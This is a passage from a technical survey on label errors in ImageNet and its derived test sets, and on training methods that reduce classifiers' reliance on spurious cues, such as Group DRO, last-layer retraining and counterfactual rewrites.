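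The rejected classes provide a test of this explanation. EVA-02 repeated them in 61% of cases and GPT-4o in 38%. The difference is larger on the 1,886 pictures in which the August annotators found no valid class. Comparing the published accuracies with and without those pictures shows that EVA-02 gave the recorded class on about 75% of them and GPT-5.4 on about 40%.

Some of this agreement may have other causes. The annotators sometimes rejected a correct class, which a more accurate model would predict more often. A domestic ferret also looks more like a black-footed ferret than like most other ImageNet classes, so a model could choose the recorded class without having learned a labelling habit.

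DINOv3 learns visual features without labels, and researchers can turn it into a classifier in different ways. One version classifies a picture using the labels of the most similar ImageNet training pictures. It gained 1.4 points from the March relabelling and repeated 54% of the rejected classes. Another version, which matches pictures to class names, gained 4.1 points and repeated 44%. The second version is also a smaller network, so the labels are not the only difference, but the result fits the explanation well.

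Northcutt and colleagues had found a stronger pattern when they compared 34 models on 1,428 pictures for which crowd workers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models fit the systematic label errors more closely.

The way the pictures were chosen probably exaggerates the reversal. Each replacement class came from a ResNet-50, and workers then confirmed it. This gave an advantage to networks that resemble ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 itself ranked second on the corrected labels. Across the whole validation set, removing the label errors left the rankings largely unchanged.

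### Disagreement between the corrected labels

Projects that correct the same test set end up with different labels. Kisel and colleagues (2024) found that 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one earlier project, but only 33% of the whole set had identical labels in every project that reviewed them.

Volkov and colleagues scored the same predictions against several of these label sets. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) provided one set, for which annotators chose a class for each distinct object from a short list of candidates. All figures in the table are percentages of the pictures to which each team assigned a valid class.

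| Labels from | Recorded class rejected | EVA-02 error | GPT-5.4 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 2.3 | 3.7 | 21.8 |
| Volkov and colleagues | 8.6 | 8.6 | 22.4 |
| Beyer and colleagues | 9.7 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 15.3 | 15.3 | 26.2 |

EVA-02's error rate varies by a factor of four between teams. It closely follows the share of recorded classes that each team rejected, as expected of a model that usually gives the recorded class. Differences in how many pictures the teams labelled don't explain the variation, because EVA-02's error rate under the August labels was close to 9% on each team's pictures.

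EVA-02 made fewer errors than GPT-5.4 under all four sets of labels, so their ranking is much more certain than either error rate. Improvements of a few tenths of a percentage point among the best ImageNet classifiers are small compared with the differences between annotators.

### People and models labelling together

The March study included an experiment on whether a model could help the annotators. They looked again at the 2,972 pictures whose recorded class they had rejected. For each one, they saw four suggestions in random order, without being told the sources: the original label, their team's first new label, GPT-4o's answer and SigLIP 2's answer.

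On about 1,500 of these pictures, GPT-4o had given a valid class that differed from the first-pass label. In about half of those cases, the annotators replaced the first-pass label with GPT-4o's answer or added the answer to it. Among the disputed pictures where the first pass had found a single valid class, they judged that class completely wrong 50.6% of the time. The earlier comparison of GPT-4o and EVA-02 therefore relied on first-pass labels that were often wrong or incomplete for these pictures.

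The other half of the disputed cases shows that GPT-4o could not have replaced the annotators. The disputed pictures were also among the hardest in the set, so the result does not mean that half of all human labels need changing.

Volkov and colleagues concluded that people and models together label better than either alone, and added a second phase in which annotators check their labels against multimodal models' answers. That phase was still under way when they published the August results.

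Model suggestions can also steer annotators. Someone unsure whether a boat is a canoe or a kayak may accept a plausible suggestion, and someone who sees 20 likely classes may notice objects they would otherwise have missed. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that even optional suggestions that don't name the model may "nudge" people. If annotators accept a model's mistakes, the new labels will favour that model and others that make similar mistakes.

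The March experiment cannot measure this effect because it had no comparison group that reviewed the labels again without suggestions. Annotators might have changed some of the labels anyway, and others only because they saw a suggested answer. Researchers could measure the effect by giving some annotators no suggestions and others a few deliberately wrong ones.

An expert outside the regular annotation team labeled the animals in the weasel family, which allows a partial check on the influence of annotators who worked with model suggestions. On 159 pictures, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 84.3% under the expert's labels, and EVA-02's rose from 73.6% to 80.5%. The multimodal model's larger gain therefore does not depend entirely on those annotators. With so few pictures, GPT-4o's four-point lead could be due to chance.

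### Label errors in derived test sets

Robustness test sets that use ImageNet's classes also contain label errors. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many without relabelling the images. They took images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer and counted how often that answer differed from the label. For ImageNet they used the new labels, so the disagreements there should mostly be the models' mistakes. They attributed any disagreement above that rate on the other test sets to wrong labels.

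On ImageNetV2, for example, the two models agreed on 6,801 pictures, and their shared answer conflicted with the label on 11.15% of them. The rate on ImageNet was 4.74%. The estimated number of wrong labels is

$$(0.1115-0.0474)\times 6{,}801 \approx 436$$

The table gives the results for all six sets in per cent.

| Test set | Conflicts on ImageNet, same classes | Conflicts on this set | Estimated wrong labels, share of set |
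|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.7 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.6 | 14.8 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.7 | 13.4 | 5.6 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 5.3 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| CounterAnimal | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

Volkov and colleagues call these lower bounds, assuming that the models behave alike on ImageNet and on the derived sets. That assumption is doubtful for test sets made to be difficult. Two models may well make the same mistake more often on sketches than on photographs, and the method would count the extra ones as label errors. It also compares ImageNet labels that allow several valid classes with derived labels that usually allow one, so some of the "wrong" labels may only be incomplete. On the other hand, the method misses every label error on pictures where the two models disagree.

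The high figure for ImageNet-A is also plausible because the test set was built from a model's errors. If a model correctly recognises a picture that has the wrong label, its answer is counted as an error, so test sets built this way tend to collect mislabelled pictures. In CounterAnimal, wrong labels would distort the comparison between usual and unusual backgrounds only if they were more common in one of the two groups.

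### What label errors do to measured robustness

Noisy selection votes explain part of the fall in accuracy on ImageNetV2, and incomplete labels may explain more. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that nearly half of the dataset's images have more than one valid class. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that such images are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original test set, and that this difference accounts for a substantial part of the 11- to 14-point fall.

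Labeling problems probably do not account for all of the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. Shankar and colleagues accepted any valid class on both test sets, and every model was still less accurate on ImageNetV2. But their labels were also incomplete. When Vasudevan and colleagues checked 100 of their model's apparent errors on ImageNetV2, 47 were valid answers or involved faulty labels, close to the 44% they had found on ImageNet. If almost half of the apparent errors on each test set are not real, almost half of the difference between the two error rates is not real either.

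Relabelling only one test set would distort effective robustness, which depends on a model's accuracy on both. Under the August labels, SigLIP2-g's ImageNet accuracy rises from 86.7% to 89.0%, while EVA-02's hardly changes. On the probit line given earlier, SigLIP2-g's predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 would rise from about 77% to 80%. Its effective robustness would therefore fall by three points, although none of its answers had changed. That is more than the gains Taori and colleagues measured for networks trained on much larger datasets. Correcting the ImageNetV2 labels might reverse some or all of that fall, so a fair comparison requires relabelling both test sets by the same rules.

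## Labelling which training examples break the pattern

Relabelling a test set does not change the classifier. Annotators can help change it by adding group labels, such as the background behind each bird, to the training examples. Developers can then make errors in rare groups count for more during training.

### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

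$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable, so Group DRO gives every group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step it picks a group at random, picks an example from that group and makes two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}\ \ \text{(then divide all weights by their sum)},\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\, q_g\nabla\ell$$

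The two η values are step sizes. Suppose all four Waterbirds groups start with a weight of 0.25, η_q is 0.1, and the loss is 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for every other group. If the losses stayed the same, waterbirds on land would have a weight of 0.69 after ten draws from each group. In practice, the network improves on that group, and weight moves back to the others.

Group DRO often does little for a large network, because a network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any group. With standard settings, Group DRO and ordinary training (ERM) both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Stopping training early kept the networks from memorising the exceptions, and Group DRO then reached 88.3%, compared with 25.0% for ERM. On Waterbirds, Group DRO reached 86.0% and ERM 6.7%.

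Networks still overfit small groups more than large ones. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size, before finding the group with the highest loss. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In networks with a strong penalty on large weights, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

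### Balancing the groups

Developers can also set the weights before training. To make the four Waterbirds groups count equally, they multiply each picture's loss by 4,795/(4n_g), where 4,795 is the total number of training pictures and n_g is the number in that picture's group, or they sample pictures with probability proportional to that weight.

| Group | Pictures | Weight per picture | Total weight |
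|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 1,199 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 | 1,199 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 | 1,199 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 1,199 |

Without the weights, a classifier that uses only the background is wrong on 5% of the training pictures, so it has a lower error than one that uses only the bird and is wrong on 10%. The weights raise the background classifier's error to 50% and leave the bird classifier's at 10%. Balancing only the classes would leave the background classifier's error at 5%, because the background matches the bird in 95% of both landbird and waterbird pictures.

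Subsampling balances the groups by discarding data. On Waterbirds, it keeps 56 pictures from each group, 224 in total, and throws away the other 95%. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

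| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Reweighted groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampled groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, where the cue is a negation word in the hypothesis. Only 7% of the training examples contain such a word, so the classifier has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation. Subsampling, for instance, would keep about 9,000 of the 206,000 examples.

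The effect of reweighting also tends to fade during long training. Linear models that can fit all the data approach the maximum-margin solution, which is the same whatever positive weights the examples have. Subsampling can change that solution because it removes examples. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar difference in neural networks. When they allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting and by 1.5 with subsampling.

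### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use group labels only after ordinary training. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces the network's final layer with a logistic regression fitted to a small, group-balanced set of held-out images, and leaves the other layers unchanged. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

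Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, so the earlier layers must have contained much information about the bird or the hair.

Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. The worst-group accuracy of a network trained with standard empirical risk minimisation (ERM) rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network trained without any examples that break the pattern rose from 38.4% to 94%.

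These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes, so they may have learned many of their bird features before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new final layer could tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained without the digits. It could not when the digit always matched, which was the only case Shah and colleagues had tested when they found that networks ignored the vehicles. Networks often learn the core feature, but they may not if it is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the training set has no exceptions.

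Retraining only the final layer doesn't always remove the shortcut. Retraining a ResNet-50's final layer on style-transferred images raised the network's shape bias from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the final layer, to medical data. They found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

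### Labels for training and labels for choosing settings

Developers also use group labels to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. They train many versions and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy each method loses when developers choose by average accuracy instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four datasets.

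| Method | Group labels in training | Settings chosen by average accuracy | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 57.9 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 54.4 | 74.1 |
| Reweighted classes | No | 63.1 | 76.2 |
| Subsampled groups | Yes | 68.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 65.6 | 80.5 |

Using group labels only to choose settings added 15.6 points for ERM. Using them only in training added 10.5 points with subsampling and 7.7 with Group DRO. ERM's score of 85.5% on Waterbirds in this study comes from a search for settings guided by group labels, which helps explain why several other studies report only 57% to 75%.

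Validation sets are much smaller than training sets, so labelling them takes less work. In Waterbirds, the validation set is about a quarter the size of the training set. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for methods that Kirichenko and colleagues compared, which need different amounts of labelling.

| Group labels used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
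| None | ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Validation set, for settings only | Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Validation set, for settings and training | DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Training and validation sets | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

DFR matched Group DRO on three datasets without using any group labels for the training set. The methods also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of having more group labels.

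### Guessing the groups

Just Train Twice (2021) guesses which training examples break the pattern instead of using labels that mark them. It trains a first network briefly, assumes that most of the examples this network gets wrong are exceptions to the shortcut, and repeats them in a second network's training data.

Garg and colleagues calculate how good this guess is. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the cue matches the class, and ε the share on which the first network departs from the cue. The share of true exceptions among its errors is

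$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Those errors are meant to pick out the exceptions, where the cue doesn't match the label. Suppose the cue matches the label in 95% of training examples. If the first network departs from the cue on a random 2% of examples, 72% of its errors are exceptions. If it departs on 10%, only 32% are. The first network's training therefore has to stop at the right time, which developers usually find using a validation set with the cue labelled. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings without such labels, Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training (ERM).

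The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) trains a network fully instead of stopping early. It then blurs every training picture and flags those whose predicted class changes. It treats the flagged and unflagged pictures of each class as separate groups, balances the groups and retrains. The table shows how often the method flagged pictures from each true group in Waterbirds. The last column, calculated from those rates, shows how often pictures from that group appear in the second training run.

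| Group | Share of training set | Flagged | Share after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 7.3% | 41% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 70.7% | 9% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 69.6% | 13% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 3.5% | 37% |

Only 169 of the 462 flagged pictures actually broke the pattern. Even so, balancing raised the share of pictures that broke it from 5% to 22%, which made the background a much less reliable cue. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups.

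Kumar's explanation is that the network has memorised the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers for them fragile. A simpler possibility is that the network relies on the background when it can no longer make out the bird. The blur spans about a tenth of the picture's width, so it removes fine details of the bird but leaves the colours of the background. The network's answer may then change mainly where the bird and background conflict. If this explanation is right, the method could fail on a shortcut made of fine detail, such as a small source tag, because blurring would remove the shortcut instead of the core feature.

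The evidence comes from one dataset and one training run per method, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur. The baseline was also weak, since ERM with settings chosen by Idrissi and colleagues was about as accurate on the worst group as Kumar's network with true group labels.

Two other recent methods change only the final layer. The one by Yazdan Parast and colleagues, which reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, finds the validation pictures with the highest loss in each class. It then adjusts the feature vectors of some training pictures until a final layer trained on them does well on those validation pictures. The method depends on the validation set containing enough exceptions, and benchmark validation sets usually contain many more than real data would.

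In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang look for features shared by pictures that belong to different classes but that the network assigns to the same one. They then retrain the final layer so that these features no longer predict that class. They argue that group labels can't capture subtle cues, such as particular pixels, that people would struggle to name.

### Five methods with very few exceptions

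In April 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five ways of correcting a trained ResNet-18 when exceptions are scarce. Besides Group DRO and DFR, the researchers tested three methods based on explanations of the network's behaviour:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that separates pictures with the cue from pictures without it, and removes that direction.
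- RR-ClArC finds the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each picture just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher, meant to be a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the altered picture joins the training set with its original class.

CFKD is the only one of the five that needs no group labels. The researchers used five sources of pictures:

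- Squares: is a small square dark or bright? The cue is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: is a celebrity smiling? The cue is the opacity of an added watermark.
- Blond: is a celebrity blond? The cue is gender.
- Camelyon17: does the tissue contain a tumour? The cue is the hospital's colour cast.
- Follicles: is an ovarian follicle growing? The cue is its size.

The first four datasets come in two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, 2% of the pictures in each class break the pattern. In the asymmetric version, the cue is rare in one class and appears in half the pictures in the other. Every rare group has eight training pictures and two validation pictures. Follicles has 1,507 pictures, and its correlation occurs naturally. The table shows the uncorrected network's test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four groups, and the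 change in percentage points after each correction. The methods that need group labels received the true labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
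| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

CFKD had the largest gain on six of the nine datasets. It led on only four by worst-group accuracy, which it lowered from 42.1% to 36.2% on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data.

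The comparison favours CFKD in several ways. One of the study's two authors, Sidney Bender, also developed the method. The study used a network trained on group-balanced data as the teacher instead of a person, which gave CFKD information about the exceptions that the other methods didn't have. CFKD also needs a lot of human work when the teacher is a person. It made four altered pictures for each original, so an expert would have to judge about 4,000 pictures for a dataset of 1,000, compared with 1,000 judgements to give each original a group label.

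DFR, by contrast, had to reuse training pictures, although its inventors recommend held-out ones. On datasets other than Follicles, it had only eight pictures per group, and the network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so retraining had little to correct. On Follicles, it had 93 per group and raised average group accuracy by 10 points, its largest gain. Group DRO also started from a network that had already fitted most of its data, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

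It was hard to choose settings with only two validation pictures per rare group, because measured accuracy in each group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a setting gives a true accuracy of 60% in both rare groups, it has a 13% chance of getting all four validation pictures right. With 20 such settings and independent results, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets all four right. With 100 pictures in a group, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about five percentage points.

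In the study, validation accuracy for P-ClArC on the asymmetric Blond data was highest when the researchers removed the cue near the start of the network, but test accuracy was highest when they removed it in the middle. This mismatch was worst for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings to choose. CFKD avoided it because its stopping point depended on how often the teacher agreed that an altered picture had changed class.

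The researchers also tried to obtain group labels automatically by clustering heatmaps, the technique that had revealed the blue strips on aeroplane pictures. They got usable labels for five of the nine datasets, mostly by drawing the clusters by hand. On the symmetric Smiling data, only 20% of the pictures assigned to one rare group belonged there.

### Cues that nobody has labelled

All methods that use group labels require someone to know the cue first. A developer might learn of it from heatmaps, a pattern in the errors or annotators' written explanations, but any of these can miss it. When researchers clustered the Camelyon17 heatmaps to separate the images by hospital, they instead found a black bar across some of the images. In the Blond data, the clusters often followed background colour. Balancing the data by hospital or gender would not necessarily have weakened either cue.

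Correcting one shortcut can also strengthen another. In the 2023 paper *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Zhiheng Li and colleagues introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of pictures of city cars and country cars. Both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, usually match the type of car. The team found that methods that reduced reliance on one cue could increase reliance on the other. Gradient starvation may explain this. Once the background stops predicting the class, the model can no longer use it to fit most of the examples, which leaves more gradient for learning the second object.

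Labelling both cues would help, but each cue with two values doubles the number of groups. With two classes and two independent cues that each match the class 95% of the time, a training set of 8,000 pictures would have only about ten pictures of each class in which both cues are misleading.

Removing a spurious cue can also lower accuracy. Khani and Liang proved this in 2021 for a type of linear model in which removing one feature changes how training uses the others. They found that accuracy can drop even when the cue is equally common in every class, and that it can drop more for some groups than for others.

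In Kumar's results on Waterbirds, balancing with true group labels raised accuracy from about 73% to 89% on pictures that break the pattern and lowered it from about 98% to 96% on the rest. These averages assume the training set's proportions of landbirds and waterbirds. Balancing should therefore reduce total errors only if more than about 14% of new pictures break the pattern. If only 5% do, as in the training set, the balanced classifier makes more errors overall but far fewer on waterbirds photographed on land.

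## Asking annotators for reasons, rewrites and marked regions

Group labels cover only cues that someone has already named. Annotators don't need a list of cues to explain a label, rewrite an example until its class changes, or mark the part of a picture that matters. These tasks usually take longer than choosing a class, so the fairest comparison is with the ordinary labels annotators could produce in the same time, although more examples of the same kind may only repeat the spurious correlation.

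### Reasons in the annotators' own words

A model that learns to predict heart disease mainly from obesity may fail at a clinic for former smokers, who are often underweight but still at high risk. Even if the records don't mention smoking, a person who sees that a thin patient has heart disease might guess that the patient smoked. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) introduces a training method based on such guesses, called UV-DRO (distributionally robust optimisation over unmeasured variables).

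Let x be the recorded features, y the class and c the hidden variable. The method assumes that the probability of y given both x and c stays the same in new data, and that only the mix of x and c changes. It has three steps:

1. Annotators see each training example with its class and write down what else might explain that class.
2. A program converts each answer into a vector, placing sentences with similar meanings close together. The distance between two answers stands in for the difference between the hidden variables.
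3. Training looks for the classifier with the lowest loss on the worst-off part of the data:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim Q}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\mid x,c]\,\big]$$

Q can be any part of the training data that x and c define, provided it is large enough (at least 20% in the experiments with crowd workers). If Q could also depend on the class, the worst part would just be a collection of misclassified examples. The method prevents this by using the distances to share each example's loss with examples that have similar features and answers, so only a neighbourhood where losses are consistently high gets extra weight.

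Annotators don't have to name the true hidden variable. Srivastava and colleagues proved a bound on the extra loss from using annotators' answers in its place. The bound is small if distances between answers roughly match distances between the true values and the answers are not too noisy.

A simulation shows why annotators must see the class. The model predicts a number y from a patient's report, which is either y or −y, and a clinical measurement, which is y plus noise. A report of 1 is a lie if y is −1, but only someone who knows y can tell. The method did not improve robustness when the researchers drew the hidden variable without using y.

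Ordinary training does badly here. If y has variance 2, the noise has variance 4, and 5% of training patients lie, least squares gives the report a weight of 0.82 and the measurement a weight of 0.09. If 80% of later patients lie, the mean squared error is 4.85, compared with 2 for always predicting the average and 1.33 for the best rule that uses only the measurement.

The finished model uses only x, so nobody needs to write explanations for new patients. The answers affect only how much weight each training loss receives.

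In the first crowd experiment, models had to recognise handwritten digits. About 10% of the 4,000 training pictures were upside down and another 10% were partly erased, while all the test pictures were upside down. Workers saw each picture with its correct digit and described what had happened to it, without being given a list of possible changes. Ordinary training reached 43% accuracy, while UV-DRO reached 48% with the workers' answers and 52% with the true transformations. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the pictures, accuracy was 42%, so the improvement came from what people had written and not from the new loss function alone.

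The second experiment used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a stop led to an arrest. Of the 2,000 training stops, 80% were in Manhattan and 20% in Brooklyn, while all the test stops were in Brooklyn. Workers read what the officers had recorded and how each stop ended, then suggested reasons for that outcome. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62%, and shuffled answers again gave no improvement.

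It is less clear that the workers' answers contained much information about location. Adding the words in those answers to the recorded observations raised accuracy at guessing the borough from 61.3% to 64.8%. Adding only the arrest outcome, which the workers had seen, raised it to 65.9%. Running UV-DRO with the outcome in place of each written answer would have been a useful control.

Both classifiers were logistic regressions. One used raw pixels and the other used recorded observations, so neither experiment shows how the method would work for a deep network trained on photographs or free text. Such a network would probably need early stopping or strong regularisation, as deep networks did with Group DRO. UV-DRO also needed two written answers per example, and the experiments did not compare collecting these answers with spending the same effort on more labelled examples.

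### Rewriting a text until its class changes

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit texts instead of labelling them. Workers had to reverse the sentiment of a film review, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Workers usually kept words such as "horror" and "romantic", which had been correlated with sentiment. These words then appeared in both the positive and negative versions of a review, so they no longer predicted its sentiment.

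The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews (before the arrow) and models trained on 1,700 ordinary reviews plus their rewrites (after the arrow).

| Test data | Linear classifier using word counts | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1 → 83.7 | 90.2 → 88.5 |
| Rewritten film reviews | 54.3 → 87.3 | 86.1 → 95.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 74.7 → 77.1 | 80.0 → 85.1 |
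| Twitter posts | 61.2 → 66.5 | 79.3 → 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 → 87.6 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

The gains on rewritten reviews are large partly because the test rewrites came from the same process as the training rewrites. The last three rows are better evidence because they test on outside sources. Across those three sources and five kinds of model, training on the mixed set gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 cases.

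This comparison matched the number of reviews but not the hours of work. A rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65, so the 1,707 training rewrites took roughly 140 hours. Ordinary reviews are much cheaper because the reviewers' star ratings serve as labels. However, increasing the number of ordinary reviews from 3,400 to 19,000 raised BERT's accuracy on rewritten reviews only from 86.1% to 88.3%. Adding the 1,700 rewrites to those 19,000 reviews raised that accuracy to 93.9% and left accuracy on original reviews at 93.2%.

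The workers also rewrote premises and hypotheses from the NLI dataset SNLI. The same hypothesis then had different labels depending on its premise, which made the clues in the hypothesis less useful. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 1,700 original and 6,600 rewritten | 73.5 | 67.1 |
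| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 64.3 |

The rewrites took four minutes each, or about 440 hours in total. Training on them improved accuracy on rewritten pairs slightly more than training on half a million ordinary examples did, but the ordinary examples led to far higher accuracy on ordinary pairs.

### How narrow edits teach new shortcuts

Later results were mixed. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) cites a study in which rewrites did not improve NLI accuracy on data from other sources. Another study found that rewrites helped with question answering only if they were much cheaper than new examples, and a third found that rewrites and new examples cost about the same.

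Joshi and He explain the mixed results with an example. A premise says that a woman's two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, which turns the entailment into a contradiction. A model that learns only from this pair will rely on the verb and ignore the number, because "two" appears in both versions. It will then miss the contradiction in "three children are eating something". The model can't distinguish a core feature that was left unedited from a spurious cue. Joshi and He also proved that, in a linear model, rewrites that change too small a part of the core features can lead to more error than using no rewrites.

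They then trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, half of them rewrites of a single kind. When the rewrites only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on new examples of that kind, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs. It scored 55.0% on rewrites that changed a negation, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary pairs. Including more kinds of edit improved accuracy on MultiNLI, even though the training set stayed the same size.

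Models trained with rewrites did better on MultiNLI than models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Rewrites raised BERT's score from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered the score of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Film reviews gave better results, possibly because a worker must usually reverse several opinions in a review, whereas changing one word can flip the label of an NLI pair.

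The rewrites also strengthened a known shortcut, since hypotheses containing a negation were contradictions even more often than in the original data. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with rewrites and 63.3% without them. Telling workers to avoid negation might not solve this, because they may find another easy pattern, as the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns.

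### Rewrites by language models

Language models can produce many more rewrites than crowd workers and can be told to vary them. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) retrieved naturally occurring text and gave it to a language model to use in its edits. Training on these rewrites helped more on NLI and sentiment data from new sources than other ways of adding data did. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) also makes edits larger than the smallest possible.

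Some newer methods first find the cue automatically. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) looks for pairs of neighbouring words strongly tied to one class. A language model then edits the subject, action or setting of the premise so that another class becomes correct, and several other models check the result. The same word pair then appears with conflicting classes. *CoBA* (2025) edits texts to counter several biases at once, but its results suggest that rewrites made for one model may not help another.

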